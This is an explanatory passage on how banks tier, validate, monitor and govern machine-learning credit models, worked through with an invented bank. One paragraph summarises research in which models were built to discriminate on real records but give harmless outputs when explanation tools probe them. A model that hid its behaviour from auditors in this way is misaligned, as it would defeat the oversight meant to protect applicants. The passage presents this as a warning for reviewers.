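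Respondents to ProSight's 2026 survey, at banks of all sizes, said they had too few staff. Asked what kept them from expanding validation, 69% named cost and 55% named talent. In the Deloitte survey, 54% of large banks had more than 100 people developing models, while 84% had fewer than 100 validating them. Three-quarters of the banks assigned less than 5% of their validation staff to AI models. Building a model takes longer than testing it, so developers should outnumber validators, but a bank that hires more developers will soon need more validators too.

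### Minor models that become important

A model's tier reflects how important the model was when the bank assigned the tier. Suppose Northmere starts offering small loans through a phone app. The first portfolio is only $50 million, so the bank puts the loan model in tier 3 and schedules its next validation for five years later. The portfolio then grows by 8% a month, reaching about $800 million after three years, when the next validation is still two years away.

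This can happen without anyone behaving badly, since the app team is pleased with the growth and the validators are busy with tier 1 models. OSFI tries to prevent it by making growth a rating factor and asking banks to update ratings after events such as a material change in a model's use. The US agencies ask banks to monitor conditions that could make an immaterial model material.

The simplest way to catch a model that has outgrown its tier is to write down in advance the condition for moving it up. If Northmere had recorded that the model must move to a higher tier when its portfolio reached $250 million, the move would have been due after 21 months. The bank's accounting system already records the size of the portfolio, so it can send the alert without relying on the owner. A change of purpose is harder to detect. No figure changes when a card manager starts using marketing scores to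 set credit limits, so someone has to ask users what they do with the output.

A model missing from the inventory has no tier. About three-quarters of the banks in the Deloitte survey believed that their inventories contained at least 75% of their models, but a bank can only guess how many it has missed. In its 2026 survey, ProSight found that 62% of institutions ask the whole organization about new models once a year. This will find models that their users recognize as models, but finding others, such as a spreadsheet inherited from a predecessor, may take a more thorough search.

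### Many small models with one shared weakness

A deeper limitation of tiers is that a bank assigns them one model at a time. Suppose ten tier 3 models each have a 5% chance of a serious error in any year, and each error would cost $2 million. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more models fail in the same year, costing at least $10 million, is about 1 in 16,000.

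Suppose all ten take a customer's income from the same data feed, and the only serious error is a fault in that feed. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the bank now has a 1 in 20 chance of losing $20 million at once. No individual model has become more important, so none moves up a tier.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) pointed out that the same technique may seem minor in each portfolio or country but be more complex or material across all of them. Machine learning may make this problem more common, because a team that has built one successful model can easily reuse the method elsewhere. The PRA also expects a model's tier to reflect interconnected data sources.

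Raising all ten models to tier 1 would add 56 staff-weeks a year at the rates in the table, and ten validators might each examine the same income feed. Northmere could instead give the feed its own tier, based on everything that depends on it, and have one person examine it thoroughly. The ten models could then stay in tier 3. To do this, the bank needs an inventory that records each model's data sources and its links to other models. OSFI includes both in its minimum list for models with more than negligible risk.

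### Whether heavy review delays useful models

Banks' lobbyists have argued that the main drawback of model review is delay. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, called for the repeal of the 2011 guidance. According to PYMNTS, the institute claimed that applying the guidance to generative or adaptive AI had delayed approval of new and updated tools by up to nine months. In a letter to the White House science office, described in FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*, the institute warned that outdated supervision was holding back tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity.

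If a new fraud model would stop an extra $500,000 of theft a month, delaying it by nine months costs $4.5 million, a loss that will not appear in any validation report. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that regulators designed the old guidance to fight the risk of using bad models, while in the new text they recognize the risk of not using models. The US agencies do now describe continued use of models as essential to banks' competitiveness.

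Senior model risk executives at US banks opposed the institute's call for repeal, according to Risk.net's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. They wanted supervisors and auditors to treat models consistently. They too had a stake, because their departments owed some of their influence to the guidance, but they also knew what the reviews had found.

The institute puts the longest delays at nine months, but delays that long can have causes other than overly thorough tests. Two validators can do 12 staff-weeks of work in six weeks, so if approval takes 39 weeks, the other 33 are spent on other things, such as waiting for a free validator, finding missing documents, repairing faults or arguing about them. Understaffing alone can produce a long wait. If the invented bank had 16 validators instead of 18, it would fall behind by 80 staff-weeks a year, and after three years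 the backlog would take the whole team 15 weeks to clear.

Cutting the tests for an important model would save part of the six weeks but leave the queue almost as long. Hiring two validators, or moving models out of tier 1 if they do not belong there, would shorten the queue more. The bank can also use an urgent model under tight limits before validation is complete, which both the US agencies and OSFI allow in some circumstances. This suits a fraud model well, because Northmere could run it on 5% of card payments beside the old model and compare the results within weeks. It would suit a new loan model less, because defaults take much longer to appear.

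## How reviewers test a machine-learning model

Northmere's loan model is in tier 1, so it goes through every test the validators have. Testing begins when the head of personal lending hands over the code, the data, a statement of purpose, the developers' own test results and a list of known limitations. She should also hand over a record of the versions the developers tried and dropped, because if they built 50 versions and kept the one that did best on the test data, its score is partly luck.

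The table gives one reasonable way to divide the work between developers and reviewers.

| Step | A result that would be a finding | Developers may | Reviewers should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Missing code, data or record of dropped versions | Assemble the package | Check that it is complete |
| Purpose and design | The model predicts default within one year, but the loans last three | Write the justification | Question it, with help from lending staff |
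| Data | An input that the bank would not yet know when it decides | Run routine checks for gaps and errors | Trace a sample of records to their source |
| Replication | The rebuilt model gives different estimates | Supply code and settings | Rebuild the model |
| Later data | Predicted and actual defaults differ widely in a sizable group | Run the standard tests | Choose the groups and recalculate the main results |
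| Challenger model | A much simpler model does about as well | Build challengers | Build at least one of their own |
| Stability | Retraining changes many decisions | Retrain the model repeatedly | Decide what to vary and see whose decisions change |
| Explanations | The stated reasons are not what moves the estimate | Produce the explanations | Test them on applicants they choose |
| Fairness | An input stands in for race or sex | Compare results between groups | Look for such inputs, with legal advice |
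| Deployed code | The live system and the tested model disagree | Run the comparison | Choose the cases, including awkward ones |

### Purpose, design and conceptual soundness

The reviewers first ask what the model predicts. If Northmere lends for three years but the developers defined default as missing payments in the first year, the model will give good scores to people who can pay for a year and then run out of money. Accuracy tests won't reveal this problem because they use the same definition.

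Reviewers then judge conceptual soundness, which is whether the model's design, including its assumptions, data and method, suits its purpose. With a regression, a reviewer can do much of this by checking that each weight has the sign that economic reasoning predicts.

The training procedure finds the relationships in a learned model, so a reviewer has no theory to assess in advance. She can examine what the model found afterwards, but people can explain almost any pattern once they have seen it. For example, if the model rates people who apply at 3 a.m. as risky, a reviewer might conclude that they are desperate, but she could explain a safe rating just as easily by assuming that they work night shifts in steady jobs. One precaution is to have experienced lending staff write down whether each important input should raise or lower the estimate before they see the results.

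Supervisors differ on how much theoretical justification they want for a model. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies accept that, for some models, measuring how the model uses its inputs or comparing it with other models may be more practical than evaluating its theoretical construction. The European Central Bank is more demanding, but only about models that set capital requirements. The ECB (2025) added a section on machine learning to its guide in July 2025 because banks had asked for clarification. In the June 2026 version, the ECB (2026) expects an economic rationale for the inputs, advice from business experts on whether they make sense, and more justification when a model has many inputs. EU law also requires risk estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Northmere's 200 inputs would be hard to defend by that standard.

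### Data and replication

Reviewers check whether the data are complete, accurate, consistent and relevant. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes these checks and others, drawing on more than a decade of managing model risk under the 2011 US guidance. Software can flag an income of $4 million, but someone has to find out whether the applicant is rich or a clerk typed two extra zeros. Reviewers can also pick 200 loans at random and trace each one to the original application. If they find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the records are wrong.

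They also look for information that leaks from the answer into the inputs, as the collections calls did in the earlier example. Testing can also introduce leaks. Developers often use cross-validation: they split the records into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. *Validation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 paper from the consulting firm Protiviti, warns validators to check whether information passes between the training and test parts when developers select or rescale inputs. Suppose Northmere's developers started with 1,000 possible inputs and used all the records to pick the 200 that best predicted default. The model's test score would be too high because the test records had helped to choose the inputs. The developers should have repeated the selection in each round, using only the four training parts.

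Next, the reviewers rebuild the model. Rerunning the developers' code can expose a missing file or a manual step. Writing new code from the documentation takes longer, but it exposes choices that nobody recorded. With either method, the results may differ from the original because the training software may use random numbers, for example to choose which records are used to train each tree. The ECB therefore expects banks to store the seeds (the starting values that make a random sequence repeatable) and, in some cases, the exact order of the training records. With the same seed, data and software, the estimates should match except for rounding. If some differ by a whole percentage point, the reviewers investigate until they find the cause.

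### Performance on later loans

A model can memorize its training data, so reviewers test it on loans it has never seen. They can hold back a random fifth of the loans, but those loans come from the same months as the rest. A harder test is to train the model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and predict defaults on loans made in 2024. The ECB wants validators to pay particular attention to both kinds of test.

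The reviewers measure ranking and calibration. Ranking is whether the model gave higher estimates to people who defaulted than to people who repaid. Calibration is whether about 6% of borrowers default when the model estimates 6%. Doubling every estimate would not change the ranking, but the model would be badly calibrated and Northmere would refuse far too many people.

Suppose the model predicted that 4.0% of the 100,000 loans in the test would default, and exactly 4.0% did. The predicted and actual rates match overall, but they differ when the reviewers look separately at the 10% of borrowers with short credit histories.

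| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 10,000 | 600 (6.0%) | 900 (9.0%) |
| All others | 90,000 | 3,400 (3.8%) | 3,100 (3.4%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,000 (4.0%) | 4,000 (4.0%) |

The model predicted 300 too few defaults in the first group and 300 too many in the second, so the errors cancel in the total but still affect customers. If the cut-off is 8%, Northmere lends to many people with short histories whose true risk is higher, and probably refuses some others whose true risk is lower.

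The errors would also stop canceling if the mix of borrowers changed. Suppose Northmere advertises to students, and the share of borrowers with short histories rises from 10% to 30%. The model would then predict a default rate of 4.4%, while the actual rate would be 5.1%. On a $4 billion portfolio, the difference would be about $27 million in unexpected defaults.

The gap is too large to be chance. With 10,000 loans, chance would usually move the observed default rate by less than half a percentage point. With 100 loans, chance could easily move the rate by three points, so reviewers should hesitate to record a finding about a very small group. They should also be careful when testing many groups. If they test 200 and flag any result that would occur by chance one time in 20, they can expect about ten false alarms. Checking the flagged groups on another year's loans removes most of these.

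Some groups are obvious choices, such as those defined by income, region or loan size. Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest using software to cluster similar borrowers, which can reveal a group that the model handles badly and that nobody thought to define. Their example is borrowers with thin credit histories and low scores. They also distinguish two causes of poor performance on a group. If the model does badly on the group even in the training data, it is too simple there or lacks useful information, and more data about rent payments might fix this. If it did very well in training but does badly on new loans, it fitted chance patterns in the old ones, and simpler trees might help.

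### Whether a simpler model would do

In the earlier comparison, Northmere's trees put 62% of eventual defaulters in the riskiest fifth of applicants, and a regression with 15 inputs put 60% there. The reviewers can convert this difference into money. If 4,000 of 100,000 applicants would default, the trees put 2,480 of them in the riskiest fifth and the regression puts 2,400 there. If the bank refuses that fifth and the average loan is $10,000, it avoids another $800,000 of bad loans by using the trees, before any recoveries. That amount could well justify the complexity, but it has to cover the cost of 185 more data feeds and a longer validation every two years.

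The difference between the two models could also be due to chance. If the test data contain only 500 defaulters, two percentage points is ten people, and the ranking might reverse on another year's loans. A reviewer should compare the models on several periods before accepting that the complex one is better.

Sudjianto and Zhang recommend challengers that are more complex than the proposed model as well as simpler ones. If a neural network given the same inputs caught 70% of defaulters, the bank's developers would know that the trees were missing something important, even if the bank rejected the network.

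### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy and make different predictions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of this. Both compare the most accurate model with all the models of the same kind whose error rates are almost as low. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the bank switched to one of those models. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of them.

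The smallest example has 100 people and four models, each wrong about a different 25 people. Any two models therefore disagree about 50 people, and all 100 predictions depend on which model someone picks. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements can't exceed their combined errors. This maximum falls as the models become more accurate.

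Marx and colleagues then used real records of US criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions from the best one for more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. The study was not about lending. It used simple linear models, so the problem is not limited to machine learning. A regression can be just as arbitrary, although a reviewer can see how it reaches its predictions.

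*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the idea from yes-or-no predictions to estimates of risk, by measuring the range of estimates that near-equal models give the same person. At Northmere, an applicant whose estimates range from 7.9% to 8.1% is a borderline case, but a range of 4% to 14% means the models provide little information about the applicant's risk. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses nine public sets of credit data, with between 1,000 and about 250,000 records each. The share of candidate models that counted as near-equal ranged from 45% to 100%, and it was 100% in four of the nine sets. Developers in credit therefore often have many defensible models to choose from, although near-equal accuracy doesn't prove that the models disagree about many people.

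Northmere's reviewers can test for this by retraining the model 20 times with different seeds and counting the applicants whose decision changes. They should also vary the training sample and settings such as the number of trees, because the ECB expects validators to check how stable the model is under changes to both its settings and the randomness of training. Twenty versions are still a small sample of the possible models, and Marx and colleagues warn that sampling can understate how much the models' decisions differ.

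Suppose 6% of applicants get a loan from some versions of the model and a refusal from others. Researchers have proposed several responses. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) offers a method for reconciling pairs of models, starting with those that disagree most. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes auditing the consistency of individual decisions. A bank could more simply average the 20 estimates and send the unstable cases to a loan officer. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary for people near it, so the review finding should cover applicants whose estimates vary widely, not everyone whose decision changes between versions.

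Reviewers also add small errors to the inputs. If a customer's income changes by $200 and the estimated risk jumps from 5% to 11%, the model probably relies on a chance pattern in the training data. Decision trees are prone to such jumps because they split the data at sharp cutoffs, such as $40,000 of income.

### Restricting the model or explaining it afterwards

To find out what a machine-learning model does, developers can either restrict it during training so that people can read it directly, or leave it complex and use other software to explain it.

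One restriction is to keep each tree to two questions in a row. No path through a tree can then combine more than two inputs, so the whole model can be written as

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

where g₀ is an average, each gⱼ is a curve for one input and each gⱼₖ is a surface for a pair. The reviewer can plot the curve for income and see exactly how income affects the score, apart from its combinations with other inputs. With 15 inputs there are 15 curves and at most 105 surfaces, which a person can look through in a few days. With 200 inputs there could be thousands of surfaces, so developers also have to limit the number of pairs. Another common restriction forces a relationship to run in one direction, so that a higher income never raises the estimated risk.

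Sudjianto and Zhang favor models that people can read directly, because explanations made afterwards are approximations and may be wrong. They are not neutral, since they helped develop free software for building and testing such models, but a bank can check the claim on its own data. If Northmere's restricted trees catch 61.5% of defaulters and the unrestricted ones 62%, the owner has a weak case for the unrestricted model, but a gap of five points would give her a good one. Even with a restricted model, a reviewer can read a curve correctly and still fail to notice that the input contains leaked information.

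Explanations made afterwards work by changing the inputs and watching the output. SHAP, a widely used tool, relies on a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Suppose the model estimates a risk of 10% for a refused applicant and 4% for an approved one, and the reviewer wants to know how much of the difference comes from debts and how much from payment history. Giving the approved applicant the refused applicant's debts raises her estimate to 6%. Changing only her payment history raises it to 5%, and changing both raises it to 10%. Debt therefore adds two points if it changes first and five if it changes second, an average of 3.5. Payment history adds one or four, an average of 2.5. Together the averages account for the six-point difference, and debt is the main reason for the refusal.

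*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this calculation to models like Northmere's. With six groups of inputs, each comparison takes 64 runs of the model, few enough to calculate the shares exactly. According to the paper, exact shares do not show that the comparison was sensible. Suppose the reviewer picks a different approved applicant, also with an estimate of 4%, whose estimate rises to 5% with only the new debts and to 7% with only the new payment history. Debt then accounts for two points and payment history for four, so the main reason changes even though the model and the refused applicant are the same. A group of inputs can also be too broad to be useful, since a poor result for "credit cards" may mean a high balance or a low limit.

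Mixing two people's details can also produce applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack and colleagues, exploited this weakness in SHAP and in LIME, another explanation tool. The researchers built models that discriminated by race or sex when given real people's records but switched to a harmless rule when given the artificial combinations that the tools create. The tools mostly received results from the harmless rule, so they could present it as the basis for the model's decisions. The experiments used public data on crime, criminal defendants and German borrowers. A bank's developers are unlikely to attempt this, and a reviewer with the code could find it, but the experiments show that a model can discriminate even when its explanation shows no sign of it.

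In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research group FinRegLab and economists at Stanford tested tools under more ordinary conditions. They applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, to models of consumer credit. One test was whether changing the inputs a tool had named moved an applicant's estimate more than changing inputs picked at random. Some tools passed reliably, but none was best for every purpose, and results depended on how people used them. Northmere's reviewers can run the same test on their own model.

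Reviewers can also check whether a model's explanations stay the same after retraining. They could use the design in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which trained 100 versions of a credit card default model with different seeds and compared how SHAP ranked the inputs in each. If an applicant's estimated default risk stays at 10% but the main reason changes from debt to income, the bank would make the same decision but explain it differently. The ECB expects explanations to be robust and accurate, and wants validators to review the explanation tools at least once a year.

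### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites the official commentary, under which the reasons given for a scoring system's decision must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

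The commentary allows different methods of choosing the reasons. For example, a lender may find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, as the two approved applicants did in the SHAP example. The reviewers should check that Northmere chose one method, wrote down why, and applies it to everyone. If the bank picks the comparison for each applicant, someone could choose whichever reason sounds least embarrassing.

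Reviewers can directly test the reasons given in refusal letters by taking 50 refused applicants, improving the factors named in their letters and running the model again. If a letter gives low income as a reason but a higher income leaves the estimate unchanged, the letter is probably wrong. The reviewer should check the applicant's other details before recording a finding, because income may affect the estimate only in combination with debt.

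### Fairness tests after the 2026 rule change

A lender can discriminate by treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex (disparate treatment), or by applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification (disparate impact). Regulation B recognized both until 2026. In April that year, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, published a rule removing disparate impact from it, effective 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The law firm adds that the OCC, Northmere's supervisor, has also removed references to disparate impact from its guidance. The bureau had already stopped using the concept in supervision and enforcement and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to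 Regulation B* (2026).

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the change on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes theirs as the second such suit. Disparate impact remains unlawful under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis. The state laws are likely to matter more for a lender that makes personal loans.

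Reviewers have to look for inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. They can train a second model to predict sex or race from the loan model's inputs. If postcode and type of phone predict race well, the reviewers check how much each improves the prediction of default and test the model without them. US lenders generally may not ask personal-loan applicants about their race, so banks often estimate it from surname and address, which makes tests involving race less precise.

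Reviewers test for disparate impact by comparing approval rates between groups. If Northmere approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the ratio is 0.75. Many analysts look more closely at any ratio below 0.8, a rule of thumb from employment law. A low ratio may reflect real differences in income or debt, so reviewers next check whether another model would predict default about as well with a smaller gap.

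*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from several with nearly equal accuracy may be considerably more discriminatory than the fairest of them. A bank that looks only at accuracy chooses among such models roughly at random. Northmere has already trained 20 versions to test stability, so comparing their approval rates would take almost no extra work, although a deliberate search would probably find a better alternative.

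Some fairness testing is ordinary model validation and does not depend on disparate-impact law. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a credit model that works well overall but makes more errors for minority applicants. Such errors cost the bank money, and reviewers can find them with the same calculation that exposed the problem with short credit histories.

### Matching the live system to the tested model

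The tests described so far cover the model in the developers' files. Reviewers also test the version on the bank's live system, which is the one that affects customers. Engineers may have rewritten it in another programming language, and it may receive data from different sources. Protiviti notes that the variety of systems banks use to run machine-learning models makes this testing harder, and recommends training validators to test on the systems their bank uses.

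The reviewers send the same applicants, perhaps 10,000, through both versions and compare the estimates. They should include applicants with blank fields, a zero income, very large debts or an application date of 29 February, because the versions often agree on ordinary cases but differ on unusual ones. The versions can also agree on every test input while the live data feed is wrong. To catch that, the reviewers have to follow original applications through the live system to the decision. Tracing a few cases this way by hand might have exposed AXA Rosenberg's coding error.

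### What this testing cannot show

Northmere knows only whether the people it lent to defaulted. If the old model wrongly refused nurses on temporary contracts, the new model's data include almost no records of such nurses repaying, so neither the developers nor the reviewers can tell from the data that they would have. The bank could learn more by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, which would provide information that few of the other tests could supply. If it made 500 such loans of $2,000 each and 15% defaulted, it would lose up to $150,000.

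It is harder to test how a model will perform in a recession when the data doesn't include one. If all of Northmere's loans date from years of low unemployment, a test on later loans shows only whether the model works in another good year. The reviewers can lower every applicant's income by 10% and see how the estimates change, but this assumes that income will have the same relationship to default in a recession as it did before. That assumption may be wrong, because people whose income falls in a recession may not be able to find another job as they could when employers were hiring.

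Tree-based models cannot extend a trend beyond their training data. If no borrower in that data had debts above 60% of income, the model treats a debt ratio of 90% the same as one of 60%. A regression would raise its estimate of risk, though perhaps by the wrong amount. Reviewers can list the range of each important input in the training data and recommend that the bank not rely on the model outside those ranges.

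Methods that measure uncertainty do not solve the problem either. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend split conformal prediction, in which the bank sets some data aside, measures the model's errors on that data and uses those errors to put a range around each new prediction. The range contains the true result with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new cases resemble the ones set aside. New cases in a recession would not resemble them, so the range would be too narrow when the bank most needed it.

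The reviewers could use outside evidence, such as another lender's losses in 2008 and 2009, or ask experienced loan officers to judge which borrowers a recession would hurt most. Both are rough guides. A lender that survived 2008 may have had safer customers than Northmere, and few of its loans came through a phone app. It may be most honest for the reviewers to state in the validation report that nobody has tested the model in a recession, and to estimate how much more the bank would lose if defaults doubled, which at Northmere would be $160 million.

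## From findings to a decision, and what happens after approval

Northmere's validators have found that the loan model predicts a 6% default rate for borrowers with short credit histories, but 9% of them defaulted. The head of personal lending wants to launch the model next month. Before then, the bank has to decide how serious the fault is, who will fix it and how far it can use the model until then.

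### Grading the finding

The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies let each bank decide how to grade findings. Northmere uses three grades. After a high finding, the bank may not use the model for the affected customers or purpose without a repair or a strict limit. After a medium finding, the bank may keep using the model, but the developers must repair it by a set date. A low finding, often a gap in the documents, can wait for the next scheduled review.

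The grade should reflect how much damage the weakness could do and how likely that damage is. Ease of repair is a poor guide to severity. AXA Rosenberg's coding error was simple to correct, but it cost clients $217 million. At Northmere, borrowers with short histories account for about $400 million of the $4 billion portfolio. Three extra percentage points of default on those loans mean $12 million in unexpected losses before recoveries, so the validators grade the finding high.

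The written finding should give the evidence, the likely cost and the result that a repair must achieve. The validators ask for a predicted default rate within half a percentage point of the actual rate for this group, on loans that the developers did not use to make the repair. With 10,000 such loans, even a perfect repair would miss that target by chance about one time in 12, so the validators should respond to a narrow miss by testing the repaired model on another year's loans.

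### The owner's response, and who settles a dispute

The owner replies in writing. She can accept the finding, accept it but propose a different repair or date, or dispute it. In a useful reply, she says who will do the work, when it will be done, and how the bank will protect itself until then.

Disputes are often about the grade. At Northmere, the head of personal lending accepts the figures but argues for a medium grade, because the model overestimates default for everyone else, so the total comes out right. The validators answer that the errors cancel only while the mix of borrowers stays the same, and that her plan to advertise to students could change it.

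In the framework taught in *Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025), a model risk committee approves or rejects models. At Northmere, the chief risk officer chairs the committee, which also settles disputes over findings. Three rules make it harder for the model owner to win by persistence. The validators' grade stands until the committee changes it, the owner presents her case but does not vote, and the minutes record the validators' view if the committee overrules them.

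The model owner may also ask the bank to accept the risk instead of fixing the model. This is sometimes reasonable, such as when the bank will retire the model in three months. But an executive outside lending should sign the acceptance, so that the person who profits from the risk isn't also the one who waives it, and the acceptance should have an expiry date.

### From the finding to a lending limit

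The committee can approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Before refusing, it should check how well the old model predicts defaults in the same group. If the old regression predicts a 5% default rate when 9% actually default, keeping it would make the problem worse.

One possible condition is to multiply every estimate for the group by 1.5, the ratio of actual to predicted defaults. With a cut-off of 8%, Northmere would then lend only to people in the group whose original estimate was below 5.3%. The correction is quick, but it assumes that the model is wrong by the same proportion for everyone in the group. The model may be accurate for a nurse in her first job and badly wrong for someone who has just closed all his old accounts.

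The committee prefers a limit. From 1 January, Northmere may lend at most $5 million a month to applicants with short histories, with no loan above $5,000. The permission ends on 30 June unless the validators have confirmed the repair. The bank can therefore lend these applicants at most $30 million by then, and a default rate three percentage points higher on that amount would cost $900,000.

The lending system should enforce the limit, since loan officers with targets might forget it. The end date matters more because it gives the owner a reason to act. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model on a promise to automate its spreadsheets, and nothing happened when the office broke the promise. At Northmere, however, the owner loses the business on 1 July if she does nothing. The bank's lawyers should also review the limit before it takes effect, because people with short credit histories are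 often young or recent immigrants, and US law forbids lenders to discriminate by age or national origin.

In ProSight's 2026 survey, 82% of institutions said a periodic review can raise a new finding, but only 40% said they would pause use of a model until a sufficiently severe problem was fixed. Some of the others may use limits like Northmere's, which can be the better choice when the bank has no replacement for the model. But reviewers have little leverage if the bank would never pause a model.

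### Using a model before validation is complete

When an urgent business need leads a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies expect the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies do not define "urgent", set a deadline for finishing the validation, or specify who may grant the exception.

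Suppose Northmere receives two requests. Criminals have found a way past the old fraud model and are stealing $200,000 a day. The fraud team has a new model, but validating it will take six weeks, and waiting could cost $8.4 million. The head of personal lending wants to launch a loan model before the quarter ends. If she waits, the bank loses some loans, many of which it could make a few weeks later. Both owners will describe their need as urgent, so the bank should ask each of them to estimate the cost of waiting in dollars and have someone outside the business check the estimates.

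An exception also weakens the review that follows. Once the model is live, customers and staff depend on it, and rejecting it means withdrawing a product. The owner also has less reason to answer the validators' questions quickly. An automatic end date for the exception restores some of the pressure on the owner, provided that an extension needs approval from someone more senior than whoever approved the original exception.

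A bank can check its own records for abuse of exceptions. The agencies mention tracking exceptions as one use of good documentation. If Northmere granted ten exceptions in a year, one or two would fall in the last two weeks of a quarter by chance. If seven did, sales targets would probably be a better explanation than emergencies.

### Monitoring, and who must act on it

After approval, the bank checks regularly that the model still performs as expected. The agencies let each bank decide who does this and which thresholds to use. In one workable division, the owner's staff produce the reports, the validators agree the thresholds before launch, and the owner acts when the model crosses one. Agreeing the thresholds early is important because, after a breach, the owner can easily argue that the threshold was too strict.

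The table gives thresholds that Northmere might choose for its loan model.

| Measure | Available after | Investigate | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank values in an important input | One day | 2% of applications | 5% |
| Missed first payments, compared with the number expected | Two months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Defaults in each main group, compared with the prediction | A year or more | 0.5 points too low | 1 point too low |

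The measure in the first row would have caught the credit bureau's switch from zeros to blanks within a day. The measure in the last row is the best evidence of whether the model works, but by the time the results are available, the bank has made another year of loans. Northmere therefore also needs the earlier measures, even though they are less conclusive.

When a model crosses the higher threshold, the report should go to the owner and the validators at the same time, so that the owner can't ignore it unnoticed. The owner then has a fixed number of days to propose a response. The agencies list several options, including overlays and recalibration. An overlay is a correction that people apply to the model's output, such as multiplying one group's estimates by 1.5. Recalibration rescales the estimates so that they match actual defaults again. If the model no longer ranks borrowers well,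 these two options won't help much, and the developers have to rebuild it.

### The population stability index

Banks also check whether today's applicants resemble the ones the developers used to build the model. The customary measure is the population stability index. The bank sorts applicants into bands by score and compares the share in each band with the share it expected:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

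where aᵢ is the actual share in band i, eᵢ is the expected share, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose Northmere uses three bands.

| Estimated risk | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

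The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so their product is never negative, and a rise in one band cannot cancel a fall in another. The index is zero only when the shares match in every band.

By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher is a major shift, though some banks use 0.2 as the upper cut-off. Northmere's index of 0.063 would therefore prompt no action, even though the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

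These cut-offs are rules of thumb from credit scoring. Nobody derived them from the losses that follow a shift or from the chance of a false alarm, and they ignore the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 100 new applications, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 roughly a third of the time. With three bands and 10,000 applications, chance would almost never produce even 0.063. The index also depends on how the bands are chosen. If Northmere merged medium and high, the same applicants would give 0.041. A bank with a few years of records can set better cut-offs by checking how high the index rose in months when the model later proved accurate.

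Even with a well-chosen cut-off, the index measures only change in the mix of applicants. It would also be 0.063 if the shares had moved from 40, 30 and 30% to 50, 30 and 20%, a shift toward safer applicants. In a recession, the same mix of scores could produce twice as many defaults while the index stayed at zero.

The index can be more useful when the bank applies it to single inputs. If Northmere's student advertising raised the share of applicants with short histories from 10% to 30%, the index for that input would be 0.27, above the highest cut-off. The index for scores might barely change, because the model underestimates these applicants' risk.

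### Plans for a model that fails

A threshold is of little use if nobody knows what to do when a model breaches it. Risk.net's *Model Risk Benchmarking*, a 2026 study of 44 banks, reports that many banks have no documented failure plan for their tier 1 models. Validation before launch was strong, but even some large lenders escalated breaches ad hoc. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers banks that have no prepared way to shut down an AI model and report its failure.

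Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan for stopping a model, which should specify who has the authority to stop it, what triggers the decision, what replaces the model, and who informs the regulator and customers. He added that a kill switch is not a control unless the bank has tested it in production.

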